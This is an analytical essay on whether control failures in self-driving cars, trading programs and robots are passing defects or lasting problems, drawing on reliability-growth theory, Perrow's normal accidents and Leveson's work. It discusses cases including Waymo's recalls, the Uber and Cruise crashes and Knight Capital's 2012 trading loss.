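# Control failures in self-driving cars, trading systems and robots: passing defects or a lasting problem

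## The two views and what each predicts

A control failure happens when an automated system acts against what its operators or the law intended and nobody corrects it in time. On 5 November 2026 three driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), found that on 1 August 2012 a defective program at the US brokerage Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. On 23 June 2017 a worker entered a robot's enclosure to adjust guide rails, and the robot started its cycle, pinned the worker against a conveyor and punctured the worker's chest, according to The Machine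 Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*, an entry in a private register that draws on a US workplace-safety record.

People disagree about whether such failures will eventually stop. They also disagree about a separate question: whether certain decisions should be handed to machines even if the failures do stop.

### Three claims

The teething view holds that present control failures are engineering defects, and that diagnosis, repair and experience remove them. Its best argument is that a company that traces a mistake in one car, such as misreading a roadworks sign, can correct the software in every car it runs, whereas when a human driver makes the same mistake, at most that driver learns from it. Waymo, for example, updated the software in its freeway-capable cars after earlier trouble with closed lanes, starting on 16 June 2026 and finishing by 29 June, according to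 its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

The teething view does not require flawless machines. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has called the technology "not perfection" but safer than human drivers. When one of the company's cars drove around a stopped school bus, she called the event an "edge case", meaning a rare situation at the margin of what engineers had prepared for. Baron reports both remarks in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. If Mawakana is right, engineers add each new edge case to the tests, and fewer remain to be discovered.

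The structural view holds that control failures come from features that remain or grow as systems improve. One is complexity, because parts that work individually can combine badly. Waymo's filing contains a small example. The company listed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards as one possible reason its cars entered closed lanes, so a precaution against one danger may have led them into another. A second feature is speed, because a machine that acts in milliseconds can do damage before anyone has understood the first alarm, and a faster machine leaves even less time. A third is human supervision, which may get worse as the machine improves because people tend to monitor a system less as it proves reliable, a tendency known as automation complacency.

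Careful defenders of both views agree that engineers fix individual defects and that some failures will always occur. They disagree about whether the number of remaining faults falls over time, as the teething view holds, or whether growth in scale, speed and complexity creates new faults about as fast as engineers fix old ones, as the structural view holds.

The principled claim is that ethically sensitive decisions need human control even where the machine performs better than people. It often accompanies the structural view, but an engineer could accept the whole structural view and want human supervisors only for as long as they reduce the damage. A falling crash rate is evidence against the structural view but not against the principled claim, which would stand even if control failures stopped altogether. Because the principled claim is about decisions rather than machines as such, it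 may apply to how a car distributes danger among the people around it, but it has no obvious bearing on where a robot sets down a drive shaft. Many of its defenders ask for meaningful human control, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and that people can trace its actions to someone who understands the system and can answer for it.

### What "out of control" can mean

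The phrase covers three conditions, and a case may meet one without the others. A system may do something nobody intended. It may act in a way that prevents anyone from intervening in time. Or it may cause a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Knight Capital's program did something nobody at the firm wanted, and nobody stopped it for 45 minutes. The SEC could still pursue the firm, which agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The settlement left open whether any individual there deserved blame. The injured worker's case is different. A robot that runs through its cycle with a person in the way may be executing its program correctly, and the fault may lie in whatever should have kept the robot still while somebody was inside its work area.

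In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject rarely say what control is before warning of its loss. Their more exact account defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account, control has four requirements and can fail at any of them. Someone in control must be able to set and revise goals. The system that person uses must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It must also have enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

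The scheme fits the first two meanings well. A car that does not recognise a construction zone has failed at sensing, and a brokerage whose staff cannot halt a program quickly enough has failed at intervening. The third meaning needs separate treatment because none of the four conditions concerns who answers for the harm. Chin and colleagues make two other points that matter for self-driving cars and trading programs. First, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, since disruption is enough, and systems far below superhuman intelligence can cause such a loss. Second, control comes in levels. A company may lose control of a single trip but keep control of the fleet, for instance by taking every car off the freeway that evening.

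### The objection to "autonomy"

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, think that much of the alarm about uncontrollable machines comes from how people understand the word "autonomous". Their example is a trading program instructed to buy shares in the best company available. When two companies tie, one version of the program sends its user a message and waits for a choice, while another breaks the tie by alphabetical order or with a random number. The second version is more autonomous, but only in the sense that its course of action is determined while it runs, from data in its surroundings, without human intervention. Lay readers take the word to mean that the machine has free will and interests of its own.

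On this view, such programs are unpredictable mainly because observers lack information about the inputs, and the unpredictability has limits. People cannot predict where a robot vacuum cleaner will be in ten minutes, but they can predict that it will not climb the wall, because it has no parts for climbing. Programs that learn also have limits. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot learned racial slurs from users and repeated them, but it did not learn to do internet banking.

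Johnson and Verdicchio argue that talk of autonomy hides the people who fund a system, write its program, choose its sensors, decide where to deploy it, and monitor and maintain it. They call the failure to see these people "sociotechnical blindness", and they reject the responsibility gap as a product of it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. He thought nobody could justly be blamed for something so unforeseeable. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the dog a battery-saving goal and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

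This seems right as a correction of language, and it is a good reason to call these systems automated rather than autonomous. It is weaker as an argument about risk. A car's bounds include steering and acceleration, which are enough to kill someone, and Knight's program did its damage just by sending orders. The reply about the robot dog also relies on hindsight, because it identifies who could have prevented the harm, whereas Matthias was asking whether they could have foreseen it. Counting people as part of the system does not favour the teething view either, since inattentive supervisors and the firm's procedures may not improve when the software does.

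### Machines, supervisors and kinds of control

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions and can alert the driver to resume control. A takeover is the moment when the driver does so. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a defined area or set of conditions, and Level 5 would remove those limits. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4, so their passengers don't need to watch the road.

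Companies still have people supervise or assist driverless cars. During tests, a safety driver sits at the wheel and can take over. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo suspended its driverless freeway service in November 2026 but left open the possibility of freeway tests outside California with safety drivers aboard. Remote assistance staff advise a driverless vehicle from a distance or, at some companies, drive it.

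A recall is a formal safety correction that a manufacturer files with a regulator. For driverless cars it is usually a software update, which seldom requires a visit to a garage. Waymo's July 2026 filing covered 3,871 driving systems, all in cars the company owned, so it had no customers to notify. The remedy included changes to operations as well as code, such as more scope for remote assistance when a car enters a freeway construction zone.

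In algorithmic trading, programs buy and sell securities, choosing what to order, when and at what price, with little or no human action on each order. It is the clearest example of why "human control" is too coarse a term. The term can mean that a person approves each action before it happens, monitors the system and can step in, or sets limits in advance and leaves the system to run inside them.

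Approval gives the tightest control, but it is the first method to become impossible as systems get faster. Knight's program sent an average of about 1,500 orders a second, too fast for anyone to approve them. Monitoring can still work at higher speeds if someone is paying attention and knows what to look for. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that pointed to an error, but the firm had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Limits set in advance work without anyone's attention at the critical moment. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that US rules require a broker's controls to address erroneous orders and orders above credit and capital thresholds that the broker sets beforehand. Exchanges also use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices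 move too far too fast. But a limit works only if it is connected to the system it is meant to stop. Knight had capital thresholds, and the SEC found that its controls could not keep orders from exceeding them.

The same choice exists outside finance. A fence that cuts a robot's power when the gate opens is a limit set in advance, and so is a regulator's order that keeps driverless cars off freeways.

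### What would count for each view

The teething and structural views make different predictions about four things that investigators can observe.

| Observation | If the teething view is right | If the structural view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per mile or per trade | They keep falling | They level off, or become rarer but larger |
| Recurrence after a repair | It is uncommon, and less common with each repair | The failure returns in slightly different circumstances |
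| New kinds of failure | They dry up where conditions stay the same | They keep appearing, and some come from the repairs |
| Many units failing at once | It ends when engineers remove the shared defect | It grows with the number of units on the same software |

Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road, while the crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The rate is the fairer test of whether the cars are improving, but it leaves out failures that don't cause a crash. A car that drives through a work zone without a collision adds nothing to the rate, and Waymo said that the November incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. Averages conceal even more in trading, where a program can run without error for years and then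 lose everything in a morning.

Whether failures recur after repair seems to be the best test of the two views. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, said that the November entries into closed lanes came after corrective actions for similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This alone is weak support for the structural view, because the first repair may have been incomplete, and a fleet that drives more freeway miles will meet more closures. Strong support would require the failure to persist after repeated, competent repairs, at a rate that does not fall as the miles driven increase.

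New kinds of failure raise a similar difficulty, because the setting changes along with the machine. In November 2026 Waymo filed a recall over intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand, after a collision in which the officer was briefly hidden from the car (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Mawakana had said of freeways that "the edge cases are different". If every expansion brings new edge cases, failures can fade in each place, as the teething view predicts, while the industry as a whole keeps having them for as long as it grows. Only a long record under fairly constant conditions would distinguish the two views.

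The shared software that allows a company to repair a whole fleet at once also allows many cars to fail at the same time. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the company's filing with NHTSA. If seven human drivers make the same mistake on the same day, their errors are mostly independent, but the errors of seven cars with identical software largely share a cause. Risk estimates that treat the cars' errors as independent will therefore understate the chance of many failures on the same day.

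The principled claim needs other evidence, most obviously on whether people still demand human control once a machine performs well. California's freeway ban does not show that they do, because the state is asking for better performance. The department has said it will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The state tightened its rules despite Waymo's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A real test would be whether people still want a human in charge of a machine that everyone agrees performs better than a human. Even then, the result would show how many people hold the principled claim, and whether they are right would still have to be argued.

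## Theories of whether failures die out as systems improve

The view that these failures are passing defects rests on reliability growth, a branch of engineering in which engineers test a machine, trace each failure to its cause, change the design and test again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), which reviews how the US military tests new equipment, explains that the biggest gains come early because the most frequent faults tend to show up first and removing them helps most. Later rounds of testing turn up rarer faults, so each repair prevents fewer failures.

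### The growth curve

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed a pattern in the test records of aircraft accessories. When he plotted total failures against total test time, with both scales logarithmic, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Larry Crow, a statistician with the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later turned the pattern into a probability model, the Crow-AMSAA or power law model. It gives the expected number of failures N(t) after t hours or miles of use:

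N(t) = λt^β

Here λ sets the scale and β shows whether the machine is improving. Failures arrive at a constant rate if β is 1, become rarer with use if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1. The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1).

A hypothetical fleet with β = 0.5 and 10 failures in its first million miles has N(t) = 10√t failures after t million miles, and its failure rate is 5/√t per million miles. The rate falls from 5 per million miles at the 1 million mark to 0.5 at 100 million. If the fleet meanwhile grows from driving 0.1 million miles a week to 4 million, its weekly failures rise from 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to 4 × 0.5 = 2. A company citing the tenfold drop in failures per mile and a critic citing the fourfold rise in failures per week would both be correct.

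Whether the number of failures per week rises depends on how fast the fleet expands. With β = 0.5, the number stays constant if the fleet's weekly mileage grows by the same amount every week. If the fleet doubles every year, the number rises until the fleet stops growing, even though each car is getting safer. Improvement also slows as miles accumulate. The invented fleet would reach its next tenfold improvement at 10 billion miles, which would take about 48 years at 4 million miles a week.

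How quickly the failure rate falls depends on 1 − β, which engineers call the growth slope. *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards institute NIST, puts typical slopes in industry between 0.3 and 0.6. At those values, a hundredfold increase in testing cuts the failure rate by a factor of 4 to 16. In one worked example from NIST, a system failed eight times in 1,500 hours of testing. The first failure came after 33 hours, but by the end the estimated time between failures had risen to 333 hours.

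A small change in slope can greatly change a forecast. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, Perrone (2025) calculated how many miles a driverless car would need before its failures caused no more than one death per 100 million miles. With a slope of 0.5, it would need 4 trillion miles, somewhat more than all US drivers cover in a year. With a slope of 0.3, it would need about 10^21 miles, or some 300 million years of US driving. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, assumed the starting values, so neither figure is a prediction. But both slopes lie within NIST's ordinary range, and the theory does not predict which one a driverless car will follow.

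The National Research Council panel likewise considers growth models reasonable for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It does not support using them for forecasts without thorough validation, which it expects would usually show that the forecasts fail beyond the very near future.

One reason is that the models assume that only the repairs change between tests. If engineers test a machine first in the cold and then in the heat, its failure rate may rise even though it has fewer faults. New functions can have the same effect, as can changes to other systems the machine has to work with. A driverless fleet faces all these changes whenever it enters a new city or starts using freeways. Its growth curve describes its reliability on roads it has already driven, so the view that failures are teething problems also depends on those lessons applying to new roads.

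### Rare situations

The Good-Turing estimate uses past incidents to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance roughly equals the share of past incidents whose kind has appeared only once. Suppose a company sorts 50 incidents into kinds and finds eight kinds, such as a loose horse or a collapsed awning, that have each occurred once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 8/50, or 16 percent. If many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably many others, about equally rare, that have not turned up yet.

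The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide incidents into kinds. It also assumes that the next incident comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones, and a move to a new city breaks that assumption too.

A steady supply of novel failures counts against the teething view only if they keep arriving at the same rate per mile. If a company permanently fixed each kind of failure after it happened once, every incident would be of a new kind. Critics would correctly see a continuing series of surprises, but the fleet might have gone from one incident a day to one a year.

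In the same imaginary company, β depends on how steeply the frequency of dangerous situations falls from the most common to the rarest. The company's total number of failures equals the number of different dangerous situations its cars have met. If the nth most common situation occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n^(1/β), probability theory gives a total that grows as t^β, which is Duane's curve. With β at 0.5, the hundredth most common situation is 10,000 times rarer than the most common, and a hundredfold increase in mileage cuts the failure rate by a factor of 10. With β at 0.8, the hundredth situation is only about 300 times rarer, so the cars have many more moderately rare situations to meet, and the same increase in mileage cuts the rate by a factor of just 2.5. Progress can therefore be very slow even when every repair is perfect, because the cars keep meeting new dangerous situations.

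### Coding errors in place of driving errors

Repairs are imperfect, and some engineers doubt that software gets safer as it grows. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer rather than removing it. She points out that NHTSA called driver error only the last event in the chain behind 94 percent of crashes and warned against reading it as the cause, though supporters of driverless cars often cite the figure that way. She adds that programming errors multiply as systems become more complex and are harder to deal with because they stay hidden until something triggers them.

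Cummings lists four crashes between 2021 and 2023 that she attributes to faulty software. In one, a self-driving car run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected the correct reading from the laser sensor.

The first half of the argument is right, because when nobody is driving, the remaining human errors are made by the people who design, maintain and operate the system. But identifying where errors come from does not establish how many there will be. The four crashes show that software can cause a crash, but without mileage figures they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate to compare with that of human drivers.

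The claim that complexity breeds errors is easier to test, because if the new errors outweighed the repairs, failures per mile should rise or at least stop falling. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a test car left its automated mode) at four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They fitted a trend to each company's disengagements per mile.

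| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1%, not distinguishable from zero |

A simple model suggested that Waymo had improved slightly, but its monthly counts varied more than that model allows. Once Pan and colleagues corrected for this, the improvement could have been due to chance. Waymo also had the lowest rate of the four. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used a model that allowed for differences between individual vehicles and also found reliability growth at some manufacturers. An earlier analysis by Banerjee and colleagues, summarised in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019),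 found that disengagements per mile fell over three years as the miles accumulated but did not reach the manufacturers' targets.

None of the four companies clearly got worse, which is weak evidence against Cummings's view. The records are old and count disengagements rather than crashes. A safety driver who comes to trust the car may take over less often even if the car hasn't improved, and the records omit dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupts. Crash rates of today's driverless fleets are better evidence.

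Cummings also argues that a system that learns from examples needs continual maintenance, because vehicles, traffic patterns and roadworks keep changing. Falling failure rates would not refute this. A fleet trained in a city with one kind of bus may misjudge the buses in another city. Such faults come from outside the software, so new ones would appear even if a company stopped changing its code.

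### Accidents without a broken part

In reliability growth theory, each failure comes from a fault that somebody can find and remove. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents have no such fault. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he classified technologies by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another fast, with little slack and few chances to pause or improvise. He argued that in a system with both, small and individually harmless failures will sooner or later combine, and people will not understand what is happening in time to stop it. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are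 frequent.

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but this showed only that the signal to close had been sent. They misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these problems was ordinary. Perrow concluded that adding safety devices may not help, since each device adds more interactions.

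Automated markets are both highly complex and tightly coupled, as the flash crash of 2010 suggests. A single robot behind a fence is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Driverless cars are harder to classify. One car can usually slow down or stop, which gives it slack, but a fleet may have less. IEEE Spectrum describes how a group of 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's remote-operations centre and caused a massive traffic jam. Stopping when uncertain is sensible for one car, but it became a hazard when many cars did it at once in a street that ambulances might need.

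Perrow's theory is difficult to test. Complexity and coupling have no agreed units, and after an accident an investigator can nearly always find an interaction that nobody foresaw. The theory also doesn't specify how often normal accidents should happen, so one every ten years and one every thousand years would both be consistent with it.

From the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to meet Perrow's description yet had very few serious accidents, among them US Navy aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system. The group called them high-reliability organisations. People there train constantly, check each other's work and report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. In an emergency, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and on a carrier even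 a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt flight operations.

Critics reply that the researchers picked organisations with good records, so their work cannot show how many others did the same things and still failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous near misses behind an apparently excellent record, and judged that Perrow's theory fitted them better. It is also unclear whether companies can copy the Navy. A carrier crew works on one ship under settled procedures, and the Navy can pay for duplicate staff and endless drills. A taxi company entering several cities a year under commercial pressure has fewer of these advantages. If the Berkeley group is right, organisations can avoid severe accidents even in complex systems, but only for as long as they keep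 up the effort, whereas the teething view holds that repairs are permanent.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks both sides of that debate confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable parts can still be dangerous. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999 although its landing legs and software probably each worked as designed. The most likely explanation is that the legs sent a brief false signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen with such legs, and the software registered it as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still high above the surface.

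In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats accidents as a problem of control. A system stays safe when it is held to constraints, such as the rule that a craft's engines must run until it has landed. Many levels enforce these constraints, from the software up through operators and managers to regulators. Each level instructs the one below, receives information back, and relies on a model of what it controls. An accident happens when instructions are missing, wrong or badly timed, or when the model no longer matches reality. The Cruise car had a wrong model of a bus. At Knight Capital, warning emails provided information, but no instruction followed.

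Leveson's theory bears on the dispute between the teething and structural views mainly because it implies that better software repairs only one level of control. A human supervisor is another level, and may become less effective as the software improves, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Leveson also argues that organisations drift towards danger under pressure to save money and time, often while their safety record looks good. She does not regard this as inevitable, because engineers and managers can design, check and restore the controls. Her method helps investigators find what to fix but, like Perrow's, does not estimate how often accidents will happen.

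### Failures that damp out

Chin and colleagues argue that eliminating every control failure was never feasible, and that anyone who aims to do so misunderstands what control is. They think the aim should be a system that can recover from its failures. They borrow this idea from Lyapunov stability, a concept in the mathematics of motion. A marble at the bottom of a bowl stays near the bottom after a small push, while a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl rolls away. Failures likewise die out in a stable system but grow in an unstable one.

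Suppose each failure triggers r further failures on average. If r is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average of two failures in total, including the first. If r is 0.9, it leads to ten. If r is above 1, the expected number keeps growing until something outside the system stops it. A company could halve the number of initial failures and still end up with more damage if r rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

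Chin and colleagues recommend several safeguards at different levels, none sufficient alone, so that the failure of one does not cause the others to fail. They also value variety among people and institutions, because those that fail for unrelated reasons seldom fail together. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) likewise criticizes AI safety work for focusing almost entirely on prevention and overlooking resilience.

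This usefully corrects both views. Failures may never stop, as the structural view holds, but they need not become disasters. Whether a failure is recoverable, however, depends on whose loss one considers. If a robot kills a worker, the factory recovers within days, but the worker's death is permanent. Because control always belongs to someone in particular, as Chin and colleagues accept, damping at the level of a company or a market cannot be the only standard. Prevention matters more for machines that can kill someone with a single error than it does in trading, where an exchange can sometimes cancel a bad trade.

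### Which assumptions decide

Much of the disagreement depends on the balance between repairs and new faults. Suppose engineers remove 10 percent of the remaining faults every month while updates and new surroundings add 5. The number of faults will settle at 50, whether it started at 500 or at 10, because at that point removals equal additions. If expansion raises the additions to 20 a month, the number will settle at 200. It will approach zero only if the additions fall to zero. The teething view is therefore most plausible for a mature system in a stable setting, such as a robot that has done the same job in the same enclosure for years, and the structural view for a system whose company is still adding places, functions and speed. The same company could fit one view now and the other in ten years.

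Theory cannot supply the numbers in such a calculation, so for each system people have to measure the growth slope, the number of rare situations left and the share of repairs that cause new trouble. Some quantities that the structural view relies on have no accepted measure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss the idea that the capability of AI systems may grow faster than people's ability to control them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap would not prove control inadequate, because the safeguards might have started with a wide margin.

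The growth curve also counts every failure equally, however much damage it does. A trading firm might replace a program that makes 100 errors a year, at $10,000 each, with one that makes a single $400 million error every ten years. Its failure rate would fall by a factor of 1,000, but its average loss would rise from $1 million to $40 million a year. For the first several years, the firm would probably see only improvement in its records.

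## Crash investigations and recalls of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the easiest of the three systems to check for failures that return after a repair. A manufacturer that files a recall in the United States must describe the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy, so anyone can compare the remedy with how the cars performed afterward.

### Uber and Cruise

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It did not calculate that a collision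 was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had programmed it to do because false alarms could cause needless hard stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

The safety driver could still have stopped the car, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's history, left the Volvo's own automatic braking switched on and put a second employee back in each car. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020. In 2021, NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes that involve automated driving,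 which is one reason later cases are better documented.

In the second case, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers who examined the crash for the company's lawyers found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to leave the traffic lane. Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay stopped after such a collision. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise later paid penalties for giving federal authorities incomplete reports of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

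Both companies found the coding errors and corrected them within months, as the teething view predicts. But neither company's cars then drove enough without a person at the wheel to show whether the corrections would have lasted. The investigators' other findings give more support to the structural view. In both cases a precaution did harm. Uber's delay was meant to prevent dangerous hard braking, and Cruise's cars pulled over to avoid blocking traffic. In Tempe the last safeguard was a safety driver who had stopped watching the road. Driverless taxis have no safety driver, but they still depend on remote staff and on managers who decide what to test and what to tell the authorities.

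### School buses

Waymo's repairs have been tested for longer, because its cars have driven far more miles without anyone at the wheel. Some of the repairs seem to have worked. Baron writes that federal officials opened an inquiry in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and odd behaviour, and closed it after the company updated its software. Waymo also recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the recall covered only software older than a November 2024 release, so the company had replaced the faulty version six months before it filed the recall. Its later recalls concern other situations, involving school buses, floods, closed lanes and police signals.

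Waymo's school-bus repair went less smoothly. Drivers in every US state must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars were stopping for such buses but then driving on too early. The company explained the cause in a filing to NHTSA on 10 December 2025, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have long had software to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, a car waiting at a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way.

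Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October and finished correcting all 3,067 cars on 17 November. The fleet was repaired within eight weeks and there were no collisions, which favours the view that such faults are passing defects. But the fault also fits Perrow's account of accidents in complex systems, because an old feature and a new one, each reasonable on its own, were dangerous together. Mawakana had called an earlier school-bus incident an "edge case". That term describes the recalled fault poorly, because stopped school buses are a daily sight in term time and the fault came from an update.

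The violations continued after the repair. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, two weeks after the fix (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and said that Waymo refused. An NTSB investigation includes two further incidents, on 12 and 14 January 2026. In the first, a person seems to have made the decisive mistake. According to the board's preliminary findings, the car stopped and sent remote staff a question about whether the bus's signals were active, and an employee wrongly answered that they were not.

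In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. That could happen even if the remedy greatly reduced violations, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. Suppose the cars committed six violations a month for the two months before the fix, 12 in all. If the fix cut the rate by 80 percent, to 1.2 a month, there would still be about 14 violations in the following year, more than half the total.

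Waymo also told Reuters, in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, later work may have fixed what the first repair did not, which is how reliability growth usually proceeds. The claim needs some caution because schools are closed for much of the summer and not every violation leads to a citation. Police issued none for the first case that Waymo identified. NHTSA has said it will try to determine what caused the later violations. The repair was incomplete if the old fault survived, but if different faults or mistakes by remote staff were responsible, the repair may have worked perfectly and still left children exposed to the same danger.

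### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway cases are harder to explain as teething problems, because Waymo tried three times within seven months to stop the same kind of failure. The table combines Waymo's July filing to NHTSA with press accounts of its November filing. The fullest accounts are Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French version of a Reuters report, and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

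| Date in 2026 | Incursions | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | It restricted freeway driving the next day and updated the software in June |
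| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed lanes | On 6 November it narrowed the conditions in which cars could use freeways |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | It added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide |

Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that during a ride in May his car sped up as it approached the signs and lights of a work zone, and that police chased it before it left the freeway. The June software, under recall 26E035, was meant to recognise such zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, whereas Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026)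 dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Both dates could be right if the company first sent the cars out without paying passengers.

Sources also disagree about when the three cars entered the closure near Burlingame that California cited in its order. Potter gives 5 November, but 9 November is more likely, because Waymo's filing places three cars in lanes closed by cones on that date and the state issued its order two days later. If so, the cars entered the closure three days after Waymo had narrowed its freeway operations specifically to keep cars away from closed lanes.

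The order of 11 November also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo tried to pass a highway patrol traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to give crews time to clear something from the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed back, and the patrol said it had no communication with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but slowed down because a police car was swerving ahead with its lights on.

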